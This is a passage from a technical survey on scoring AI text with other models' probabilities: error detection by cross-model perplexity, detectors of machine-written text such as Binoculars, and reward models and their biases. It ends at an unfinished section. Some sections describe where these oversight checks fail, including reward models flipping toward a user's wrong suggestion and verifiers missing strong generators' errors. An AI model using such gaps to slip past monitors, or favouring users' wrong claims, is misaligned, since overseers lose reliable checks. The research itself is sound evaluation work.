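The first three methods each take one forward pass of the reader. A reader that writes its own answer needs another pass for every token, up to 256 for a mathematics solution. Gorbett and Jana estimate that methods that generate text take one to two orders of magnitude more compute. On MMLU, where the answer is one letter, comparing answers takes about as much compute as CMP and works about equally well. On mathematics, it takes far more compute but raises the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.90, which is probably worthwhile when the answers matter.

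Asking the reader was nearly useless on MMLU and trivia, but these readers were small and the result seems sensitive to details. On mathematics, asking scored 0.60 in the main comparison but only 0.46 in a separate run on eight pairs, and those same pairs had scored higher in the main comparison. Asking worked much better on trivia for Obeso and colleagues, so the low scores here are weak evidence against prompted judges in general.

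Gorbett and Jana also found that CMP hardly worked on the tiny Gemma model's mathematics answers, only 5% of which were right. They suggest that with so few right answers, the second model has no contrast between right and wrong to detect. But comparing Gemma's answers with Qwen-7B's gave an AUROC of 0.96 on the same material, so the contrast was detectable, though not from the token probabilities.

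### Length, wording and rarity

Token probabilities work badly on mathematics partly because perplexity is an average. Suppose a 100-token solution has one wrong digit with a probability of 0.02, and every other token has a probability of 0.9. Its perplexity is about 1.15, compared with 1.11 if the digit's probability were also 0.9. A correct solution in a slightly unusual style, with a probability of 0.8 for every token, has a perplexity of 1.25, so it looks worse than the wrong one.

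Scoring only the final number lowered the average AUROC across eight model pairs from 0.66 to 0.62, though the effect varied widely. When Qwen-7B read OLMo-7B's answers, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.85, but when it read Qwen-0.5B's, the AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.46. The average probably fell because the reader has already processed the working by the time it reaches the final number. If the working contains "7 × 8 = 54", the reader should predict a final answer based on 54.

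Wording causes a different problem. If each answer expresses a single claim, its probability is a product of two terms:

p(answer) = p(claim) × p(wording | claim)

Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that a bridge opened in 1931, which is true, and 0.05 to the claim that it opened in 1932. The generator writes "Nineteen thirty-one saw its opening", wording that has a probability of 0.01 given the correct claim, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.009. A false answer giving 1932 in ordinary wording, with a probability of 0.5 given that claim, has a probability of 0.025. The true answer is therefore more surprising, even though the reader gives its claim a much higher probability. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that CMP can penalize phrasing in this way, and they consider CME less sensitive to it. Detectors of machine-written text use the same quantities to judge style,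 which is another sign that these quantities depend heavily on wording.

Rare words also get low probabilities even when they are correct, so a true answer that names an obscure village can look more surprising than an invented one that names London.

### When accurate text is the more surprising

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tried scoring a model's answers with a second model's output probabilities in *SelfCheckGPT*, with poor results. Gorbett and Jana cite that paper but write that they know of no earlier work that used this method. In *SelfCheckGPT*, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and annotators marked each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate (27%), partly inaccurate (33%) or entirely made up (40%). Each passage's human score was the average over its sentences. Manakul and colleagues then measured the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the human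 scores and various automatic ones.

GPT-3's own average surprise had a correlation of 0.57, while LLaMA-30B's average surprise on the same passages had a correlation of only 0.22. LLaMA's entropy did better, at 0.34, which suggests that the probabilities of the alternative tokens at each position provide information that the probability of the written token does not. The paper's own method drew 20 more passages from GPT-3 on the same subject and asked ChatGPT whether each one supported each sentence of the original. It had a correlation of 0.78.

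Other readers did worse than LLaMA-30B. The correlation between average surprise and inaccuracy was −0.03 with LLaMA-7B as the reader and −0.39 with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. When the score used only the most surprising token in each sentence, GPT-J's correlation fell to −0.51. These negative correlations mean that more accurate passages tended to be more surprising to the reader. Manakul and colleagues suggest that models differ in how they write, so even common words can have a low probability for a reader with a different style.

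Style alone does not easily explain why the sign reversed, because GPT-3 also wrote the accurate passages. An accurate biography contains specific names and dates, which a weak reader cannot predict, while an invented one may be full of stock phrases. Accurate details should be less surprising to a reader that has learned more facts. The LLaMA results fit this explanation, since the correlation rose with the size of the reader, from −0.03 to 0.13 and then 0.22.

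### Weighting the words that matter

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, blamed how Manakul and colleagues had averaged the probabilities, not their use of a second model. Their own method, FOCUS, first scores each token by adding its surprise to a measure of the reader's uncertainty at that position, then makes four corrections.

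The first is to count only nouns and named entities, such as people, places and dates, and to ignore the words between them.

The second deals with errors that repeat. One passage falsely stated that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics, and it repeated the claim two sentences later. The reader gave "2012" a much higher probability the second time, because it had already seen the claim. FOCUS therefore passes the scores of earlier keywords on to later ones:

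ĥ_i = h_i + γ Σ_j w_ij ĥ_j

Here h_i is the keyword's own score, ĥ_i is the corrected one, and w_ij is the share of the reader's attention from keyword i that goes to the earlier keyword j. The factor γ, set to 0.9, shrinks the penalty with each step. In another passage, a repeated sentence about a politician's membership of a United Nations delegation scored only 1.4, and the penalty raised the score to 54.

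The third correction is for words that have many reasonable competitors. After "Caquatto was born in", the text could continue with a town or a year, so the correct year, 1992, gets a low probability even from a model that ranks it as the most likely year. FOCUS inserts each entity's type, such as "date", before the entity, so that 1992 competes mainly with other dates. The last correction adjusts for how rare each token is in general text.

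With LLaMA-30B as the reader, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 without corrections to 0.56 with keywords only, 0.59 with the penalty and 0.77 with entity types, and stayed at 0.77 with the adjustment for rarity. Most of the gain came from the entity types, so competition between different kinds of continuation seems to have been the main fault in the raw probabilities. The uncorrected 0.51 is far above Manakul and colleagues' results for the same reader, so the basic score and set-up account for part of the improvement over them. The final 0.77 almost matches the 0.78 of their sampling method and requires no further passages from GPT-3.

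FOCUS depends on entity-recognition software, which Zhang and colleagues report sometimes makes mistakes, such as labelling a television drama as an organization. Much of the method's success also seems to come from biographies, which are full of names and dates. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), FOCUS averaged 0.392 over twelve datasets, compared with 0.385 for plain perplexity. It was clearly better on medical questions but worse on several other tasks, including summaries of news articles. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested five methods of this kind and found that they flagged too much and struggled to locate the hallucinated words.

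### Learning from the whole distribution

One can train a model to find patterns in the probabilities instead of designing corrections by hand. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, point out that a token's probability is ambiguous on its own. A token with a probability of 0.1 may be the most likely of many candidates, or far less likely than the top one. If a token has a probability of 0.5, the other half may belong mostly to one alternative or be spread over hundreds.

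Their detector, LOS-Net, is a transformer with about a million parameters. For each position in an answer, it receives the 1,000 highest probabilities in descending order, along with the probability and rank of the token that appears there, but not the words themselves. Sorting the probabilities removes the differences between vocabularies, so the same detector can run on the output of several models. Once the probabilities are available, scoring an answer takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

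Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed LOS-Net to use the generator's own probabilities, and some closed models provide a few of the highest. A separate reader's forward pass produces inputs of the same form, so the method could also work when only the generator's text is available. However, it would need labelled answers for training and would lose CMP's main practical advantage.

### Training a reader to imitate the generator

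Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, try to make the reader model more like the closed model whose answers it reads. Their method, DisAAD, collects ten answers from the closed model to each of 100 prompts, favouring answers that agree with one another. It then fine-tunes a small Llama 3 model to write similar answers. A second network learns to distinguish the imitations from the originals, while the small model also learns to make them harder to distinguish. The trained small model then reads and scores new answers from the closed model.

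The score uses logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. DisAAD takes the K largest logits at each position, sets any negative ones to zero, and treats the results α₁ to α_K as amounts of evidence for each token. One part of the score measures how evenly the evidence is spread. The other measures how little there is in total:

EU = K / Σ (α_k + 1)

Two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each whether their logits are both 10 or both 1, but EU is 0.09 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. DisAAD multiplies the two parts and averages the product over the least reliable tokens, so that a long answer doesn't dilute the effect of a single bad word. Ordinary next-token training depends only on the differences between logits and does not fix their overall level, so whether the total measures knowledge is an empirical question.

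On GPT-4's answers, DisAAD with a 3-billion-parameter reader had an AUROC of 0.81 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 0.70 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on TriviaQA. The average was 0.73, versus 0.62 for the best method that draws several answers from GPT-4.

However, the same reader scored 0.78 on TruthfulQA without any imitation training. The training added 0.03, about as much as the reported variation between runs, and it added 0.02 to 0.03 for two other generators. Most of DisAAD's performance on this test therefore comes from using an ordinary small model as the reader and from how the method scores its logits. The training and test questions also overlapped, because half of the training prompts came from TruthfulQA and the test used 800 of its 817 questions. The trained reader had been trained on GPT-4's answers to some of the test questions, but not on whether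 they were right.

Cui and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter reader (0.80) did better than readers with 1 billion (0.78) or 8 billion (0.78) on answers by Llama 2 70B. They attribute the drop at 8 billion to overconfidence in larger models. The differences are small and come from one dataset. In experiments by Manakul, Zhang and their colleagues, larger readers within a family usually did better.

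Imitation could help with the problem, described above, that ordinary GPT-4 wording looks surprising to a small model. A thousand sample answers can't teach the small model much of what GPT-4 has learned, but they can teach it how GPT-4 phrases things. Imitating GPT-4 too closely would be a disadvantage, because a perfect copy would give GPT-4's confident errors the same high probabilities as GPT-4 does, and would miss the errors that a second model is there to catch.

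## What do perplexity-based detectors of machine-written text measure?

Researchers were using the probability a language model assigns to a text to tell machine writing from human writing years before Gorbett and Jana used it to look for errors. Language models favour tokens to which they assign high probability, while people often choose words that a model would not predict, so machine-written text tends to have lower perplexity, meaning that it is more predictable to a model. But perplexity also depends on the subject, the genre and the prompt, and the best-known detectors are mostly attempts to correct for this.

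### Small changes to a text

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues compared each passage with slightly altered versions of itself in *DetectGPT* (2023). If a model wrote the passage, most small changes should make it less likely under that model. Changes to a human passage could make it either more or less likely. The score is

d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) Σ_i log p(x̃_i)

Here p(x) is the probability the generator assigns to the whole passage, and x̃_1 to x̃_k are the altered versions. A second model, T5, makes each version by replacing random two-word spans until about 15% of the words have changed. The generator then scores the original and, typically, 100 versions. If the original has a log-probability of −200 and the versions average −215, d is 15, which suggests that a machine wrote the passage. If a human passage scores −240 and its versions average −241, d is only 1. The method divides d by the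 standard deviation of the versions' scores and flags the passage if the result is above a threshold. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as measuring curvature, because machine-written text should lie near a peak of the probability function.

DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training. However, it takes about a hundred extra forward passes per passage and, in its basic form, needs the probabilities that the generating model assigns to the text.

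Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, cut the cost by considering one position at a time. They leave the preceding text as it is and compare the token that appears at each position with the tokens a model might have put there:

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

μ = Σ_t Σ_v q(v | x_<t) log p(v | x_<t)

The probabilities p come from a scoring model and q from a sampling model, which can be the same model. μ is the log-probability the passage would have on average if the sampling model had chosen each token given the text before it, and σ is the standard deviation around that average. Computing these values takes one forward pass of each model, which made the method 340 times faster than DetectGPT. Human passages typically score near 0 and machine-written ones near 3.

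If one model is used for both roles, −μ is its total entropy over the passage. When five open generators scored their own text, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and log-probability alone had 0.87. Fast-DetectGPT, which combines them, reached 0.99. Entropy contributes an estimate of how much surprise to expect from a given passage.

### The capybara problem

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, make a similar correction by dividing instead of subtracting. Their score is the ratio of log-perplexity to log cross-perplexity:

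B(x) = log PPL / log X-PPL

log X-PPL = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v q(v | x_<t) log p(v | x_<t)

In the standard version, p comes from Falcon-7B-Instruct and q from Falcon-7B, two open models that differ mainly in their final training. The top of the fraction is the text's average surprise per token under the first model. The bottom is the expected value of that average if the second model had chosen each token. A score below about 0.9 counts as machine-written. If one model supplied both p and q, the top would be the logarithm of CMP from the previous section, and the bottom would be CME.

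The ratio is meant to solve what Hans and colleagues call the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result is predictable given the request, but a detector processes only the resulting passage, in which a capybara studies black holes. The passage's perplexity was higher than the average for either human or machine text, so a detector based on perplexity alone would have classified it as human-written.

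A simplified example with a single token shows how the ratio helps. Assume that both models give the same probabilities.

- In an ordinary sentence, one word has a probability of 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each. A person picks one of the five, with a surprise of 2.30. The expected surprise is 1.50, so the ratio is 1.54.
- In the capybara story, one word has a probability of 0.08 and 92 others have 0.01 each. A machine picks the likeliest word, with a surprise of 2.53. The expected surprise is 4.44, so the ratio is 0.57.

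The machine's word is the more surprising of the two, but far less surprising than most alternatives in its context. The actual capybara passage scored 0.73 on Binoculars, well inside the machine range. Changes of style also had little effect. When Hans and colleagues told a Llama 2 model to write like a pirate, recall fell by only 1%.

The correction is still an estimate, because the prompt remains unknown. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) presents a method that tries to restore some of the missing context before scoring. Averaged over five tests, the method caught 82% of machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 73% for an earlier method using the same family of models.

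### Why another model can do the scoring

Neither Falcon model wrote the capybara passage. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) points out that Binoculars uses its second model to represent a typical machine continuation, without assuming that this model generated the text. Bao and colleagues suggest that such substitutes work because language models learn from similar human-written text and so share many features. Hans and colleagues add that most models have nearly the same architecture and probably train on web pages from similar years.

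Bao and colleagues measured how much detection worsens when other models substitute for the generator. They scored text from five open generators with GPT-Neo-2.7B and took the alternative tokens from GPT-J. For the three generators other than these two, AUROC was between 0.013 and 0.035 lower than when each generator scored its own text. On text by ChatGPT and GPT-4, the substitutes gave an average AUROC of 0.93. For closed models that reveal a few of their highest token probabilities, *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the rest, so the closed model can score the text itself.

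Early work found that small substitutes could work better than large ones. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, ran DetectGPT's test with 23 models on text from 15 generators. On ChatGPT's text, OPT-125M had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the larger OPT-6.7B and 0.45 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Partly trained models also did better than fully trained ones. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that large models give human text high probabilities too, which narrows the gap between human and machine text, and that a model tends to give low probabilities to text from generators smaller than itself.

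This reverses the usual pattern in fact-checking, where larger reader models mostly do better. Recognizing typical wording takes much less knowledge than recognizing a wrong date. But the result comes from one test with generators from 2023, and later detectors worked well with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

Binoculars' accuracy still depends heavily on the choice of scoring models. In *NormDetect* (2026), it caught 41% of machine-written texts with one pair of models and 0.7% with another, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A newer pair isn't necessarily better. Visokay, Pan and colleagues tried Binoculars with Qwen2.5 models in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), but the AUROC on English text was only 0.70, so they went back to the older Falcon pair.

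### Newer generators

Hans and colleagues originally reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found nothing like this on scientific abstracts. They took 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT existed and had 23 model versions condense each one into bullet points and write it out again. This is the share of rewrites that each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate:

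| Model that rewrote the abstracts | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.8 | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Median of all 23 versions | 4.3% | 2.5% |

The detectors' age can't fully explain the misses, because they also missed almost all the GPT-4 text, and Binoculars had caught about 90% of GPT-4 text in the original tests. Other possible reasons are that abstracts are formal and that each rewrite kept the content of a human text. The scoring models may also have been trained on the published abstracts, which would make the human versions look machine-written and require a stricter threshold.

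Results on text that models wrote directly are better but very uneven. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Binoculars on three recent benchmarks in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*. At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars caught 86% of machine-written texts on HART, 24% on GEN and 9% on DetectRL-X. Its AUROC on GEN was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. *MELD* (2026) reports AUROCs for Binoculars that range from 0.79 on an older collection to 0.45 on its own evaluation set.

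The signal reverses for some generators. Tang and colleagues scored texts by their average log-probability under Falcon-7B and treated likelier texts as machine-written. The AUROC was 0.78 for text by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but 0.03 for text by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The smaller model's text was therefore almost always less likely than human text, so reversing the score would have separated the two nearly perfectly. But someone who doesn't know which model wrote a text can't know whether to reverse the score.

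Token probabilities can still support a much better detector. Tang and colleagues' method runs Falcon-7B twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the previous token. It measures how much the earlier text raises each token's probability, then subtracts the average rise expected from Falcon's own predictions. At the same 5% false positive rate, it caught 93% of machine-written texts on HART, 80% on GEN and 66% on DetectRL-X. These results come from the method's developers. The method too caught only 37% of GPT-OSS-20B's texts.

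Classifiers trained on labelled examples do better when the examples are up to date. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a separate classifier on each model version's rewrites, and it typically caught 99.9% of that version's other rewrites. When they trained only on earlier versions from the same company, the classifier caught 27% of GPT-5's rewrites and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model released in August 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

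Another option now is to ask a strong model directly whether a machine wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave recent models documents from 24 datasets with a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human-written English ones. A newer version of Pangram did about equally well. The ability is recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o judged who had written the prose with only 55% accuracy, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. A frontier model's stated judgment of authorship therefore looks far more reliable than a small model's token probabilities, although no one has compared them on all the same texts.

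Binoculars is worse at detecting texts that people and models wrote together. Visokay and colleagues found that, with a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught 73% of machine-written texts in RAID, a benchmark of text from mostly 2023 models, but only 34% of texts that people had written with current models. Rewording a text also generally weakens detection. Binoculars caught 15% in languages other than English, probably because the Falcon models are weak in those languages.

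### Human text that looks machine-written

False positives depend heavily on the threshold. In *RAID* (2024), Fast-DetectGPT flagged 47% of human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7% at 0.95, while Binoculars flagged almost none at any threshold tested.

But a detector with a low average error rate can still get some texts wrong consistently. Language models have seen the US Constitution so often that they can predict much of it word for word, and its Binoculars score is 0.76, almost as low as that of the capybara passage. Hans and colleagues tried eleven famous texts, and the detector classified three as machine-written. They argue that a machine-text detector should do this, since a language model could easily produce these texts. That describes the score fairly, but it also means that the score measures how typical a text is of machine output rather than who wrote it.

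Non-native writers face a more serious risk, since a false accusation of cheating can harm a student. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. One plausible reason is that a smaller vocabulary makes writing more predictable. Hans and colleagues later tested Binoculars on essays from a website where learners of English ask for feedback. It correctly classified 99.67% of them as human, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar.

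This is good evidence that Binoculars avoids the extreme error rates of those older detectors. It is weaker evidence that the method treats all writers equally, because the test compared learners' essays with their corrected versions, which keep much of the original vocabulary. A comparison with native speakers' essays on the same topics would be more informative.

### Authorship and accuracy

A chatbot's correct and incorrect answers are equally machine-written, so a perfect authorship detector would flag all of them and have an AUROC of 0.5 for finding the wrong ones. Binoculars also confidently classifies random strings of tokens as human, giving them an average score of about 1.35, compared with about 1 for real human writing. Its scores therefore don't indicate whether text is sensible or correct.

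Detectors use high perplexity as a sign of human writing, while cross-model methods use it as a sign of error, so the two uses can conflict. Low perplexity may mean only that an answer sounds like a language model's writing, so it is not evidence that the answer is reliable. Models used as judges can also favour familiar text.

Measured with Falcon-7B, the smaller GPT-OSS model's text had higher perplexity than human writing, while the larger model's had lower. An overseer who checked both models and flagged every text above a fixed perplexity would therefore flag far more of the smaller model's output, even if both were equally accurate. Comparing only answers by the same generator to similar questions would avoid much of this problem.

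## What do reward models know about the text they score?

A reward model is a language model that gives a text a numerical score. Developers use these scores to choose the best of a chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot. A reward model computes the score from its own hidden states, usually for text that another model wrote, so it is also a reader. Most of the probes described so far were fitted to readers with frozen weights, but training adjusts a reward model's hidden states and its scoring rule together.

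To build one, developers take a trained language model and replace the part that produces token probabilities with a single linear function, the reward head. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the score as

r = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state after the last layer, at the answer's last token. This is a linear probe without the sigmoid.

The training labels are comparisons. A person or a model sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard way to learn from such choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

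p(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first is about 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller did prefer it and 1.70 if not. Training adjusts the head and the layers below it to reduce the average loss.

Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 2.0 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a wrong answer to one question can outscore a right answer to another. The usual measure of success is accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, with ties counting half. This is the same calculation as AUROC, except that it compares only answers to the same prompt.

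### Answers, steps and verdicts

The model just described is an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a whole answer. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics. It computes each score from the hidden state at the end of the step, which depends only on the problem and the text up to that point. An outcome model can also score each step, because its head can be applied at any token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) counts a step as correct if the outcome model's score has changed by more than a chosen threshold since the end of the previous step.

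A generative reward model writes its reasoning and then a verdict, and its score comes from that text. It is a kind of prompted judge, sometimes with extra training.

Two language models can also provide an implicit reward without a reward head. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, and the result defines a score:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

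Here π(y | x) is the probability the trained model gives to answer y after prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant. If the answer's log-probability is −40 under the trained model and −43 under the earlier one, and β is 0.1, the score is 0.3. Rare words and unusual phrasing cause problems for cross-model perplexity, and dividing by the earlier model's probability cancels some of their effect. *RewardBench* (2024) tested implicit rewards alongside models with a reward head.

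### Choosing the right answer

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, with answers mostly from 20 models. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. For the factual questions, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers and answers from models told to make subtle errors. Two language models had to agree on whether each answer was accurate.

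The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, got 84.6% of the factual questions right, so it must have ranked the accurate answer above a given inaccurate one between 85% and 95% of the time, depending on how its mistakes were spread. It scored 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a prompted judge, did worse on facts (75.5%) but better on mathematics (89.8%), probably because it can work through a problem before judging the answers.

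How well a reward model judges text also depends on what it learned before reward training. Malik and colleagues trained reward models and found that those based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in mathematics, where Qwen models are strong.

These results don't show how well reward models score text from an unfamiliar generator, because the benchmark doesn't separate generators whose text was in a reward model's training data from new ones. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that reward models performed worse on new datasets, but the prompts, the sources of the answers and the labelling rules all changed together. *RubricBench* (2026) criticizes RewardBench 2 and similar tests for keeping outdated or trivial tasks that don't challenge the best models.

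### Finding the wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 mathematics solutions from 12 Qwen and Llama models. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, if there was one. A model being tested must identify that step or report that there is none. Its F1 here is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, unlike the F1 in earlier sections.

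Checking only the final answer isn't enough. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for school problems (GSM8K) and 51.8% of those for the hardest problems (Omni-MATH).

The existing process reward models had average F1 scores of only 27 to 42. Zheng and colleagues blame the models' training labels. The developers had a language model finish each partial solution many times, then labeled the partial solution's last step with the share of correct final answers. This share depends on which model finishes the solution, because a weak model may fail after a correct step and a strong one may recover from a wrong step. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on human labels instead, it scored 56.5. The reasoning model o1-mini, simply prompted to find the error, scored 87.9.

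ProcessBench is still in use, for example in *GPRM* (2026), but its generators are old. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, built a harder test from 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps. These are F1 scores for finding the first error:

| Model | How it judges | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
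| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | process reward model | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | prompted | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 did best on Hard2Verify, with 69.7. The weaker models failed mainly by marking nearly every step as correct. Hard2Verify also has harder problems, more proofs, and stricter rules that count any step building on an earlier mistake as wrong, so the drop can't be attributed to stronger generators alone.

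In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) prompted 15 models to judge solutions written by all 15. They isolated the generator's effect by comparing errors on the same problems. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same trend, while most accepted correct solutions reliably whichever model had written them. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made visible slips, whereas strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A trained reward head might do better than these prompted judges, but it would also lack visible slips to detect in the strong generators' solutions.

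### Length, confidence, agreement and style

A labeller may choose an answer because it is longer, friendlier or better laid out, and a reward model learns these preferences along with any preference for accuracy. RM-Bench measures the effect of style by pairing right and wrong answers written in different styles. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results in which an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model got 88.9% of the easy pairs right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, got 97.0% of the easy pairs and 86.5% of the hard ones right. Better training can therefore remove much of this bias.

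Other biases remain in the newer models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including that leader:

- **Length.** An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones overcorrected, and more often ranked a wrong answer above a correct one if the correct one was wordy.
- **Confidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
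- **Agreement.** Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models now favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. For the RewardBench 2 leader, the figure was 31%.
- **Style.** For each of ten language models, they measured whether rewards rose or fell when that model gave a text a higher probability than the others did. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had some of 0.2 to 0.4.

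The agreement result is the most worrying for oversight. These reward models could pick out the right answer, but one sentence from the user was enough to change their ranking. A reward model can learn such a bias from its labels even when the labeller was instructed to avoid it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model with one visible weight per trait to the choices of a Gemma model. Gemma had been given a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy still came out positive, whereas it was negative when GPT-OSS was the labeller.

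### What the hidden states contain

Because the score is a single dot product, one can apply the reward head to the hidden state after every layer and see where two answers' scores diverge. Nadaf did this for about 695 pairs of answers. The gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers in an older Skywork model, and between 64% and 78% of the way in ArmoRM. Earlier layers may still contain information about quality, because the head fits the last layer's hidden states and the method misses anything that earlier layers represent along other directions. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using the model's own mathematics solutions, and reached about 80% accuracy on correctness at every layer. That model had no reward head, so the information did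 not come from reward training.

Nadaf also split the score into the contributions of individual blocks. The last three feed-forward blocks contributed most in the Skywork model. But when Nadaf swapped each block's output between the good and bad answers in a helpfulness pair, the earliest blocks had the largest effect. The rank correlation across blocks between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 over only three pairs. A large contribution to the score is therefore poor evidence that a block caused the preference.

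Nadaf's analysis of concepts also needs careful interpretation. In the Skywork model, pushing hidden states one unit along a "confidence" direction raised the reward by 0.77, and a "hedging" direction raised it by 0.71. Since these concepts are near opposites, both directions probably contain something else that the examples had in common.

Sparse autoencoders, another tool for this, break a hidden state into a small number of active features, which people can try to interpret. *SAFER* (2025) found safety-related features in a reward model and used them to choose which preference data to corrupt or clean. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the score itself from such features. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.8% on RewardBench 2, so making a reward model more interpretable need not ruin its accuracy. Finding a feature for correctness is harder. *Reward-Informed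 Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) found only modest differences spread over many features. One of the clearest features responded to mathematical symbols, and another to words such as "think" and "formula".

### Information that the score leaves out

A reward model computes its score, a single number, from a hidden state of several thousand numbers, so the hidden state may contain information about correctness that is lost in the score. Fein and colleagues came closest to testing this. They recorded whether a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answer and checked which version scored best. Ideally, the high-confidence version would score best only on questions that the model ranks correctly. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlation between ranking the right answer first and the confidence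 level that scored best was only 0.18.

They then estimated a direction p for each confidence level, as the difference between average hidden states, and removed it:

h_new = h − α (p·h) p

With α = 1, this deletes everything along p. The correlation rose to 0.39, so the hidden state contained information about the model's reliability that a general preference for certain confidence labels had masked. This improvement did not hold for the two Llama-based models, where the same step reduced the correlation to between 0.10 and 0.13 and only a half-strength version helped. A more direct test would be to train a probe for correctness on the same hidden states and compare its ranking with the reward, which Fein and colleagues did not do.

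Removing a direction also reduced the biases towards length, confidence and position in a list, and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one percentage point. It failed for agreement, because any change that made the models agree less with users' wrong suggestions also made them agree less with the right ones or had other drawbacks.

### When the score becomes a target

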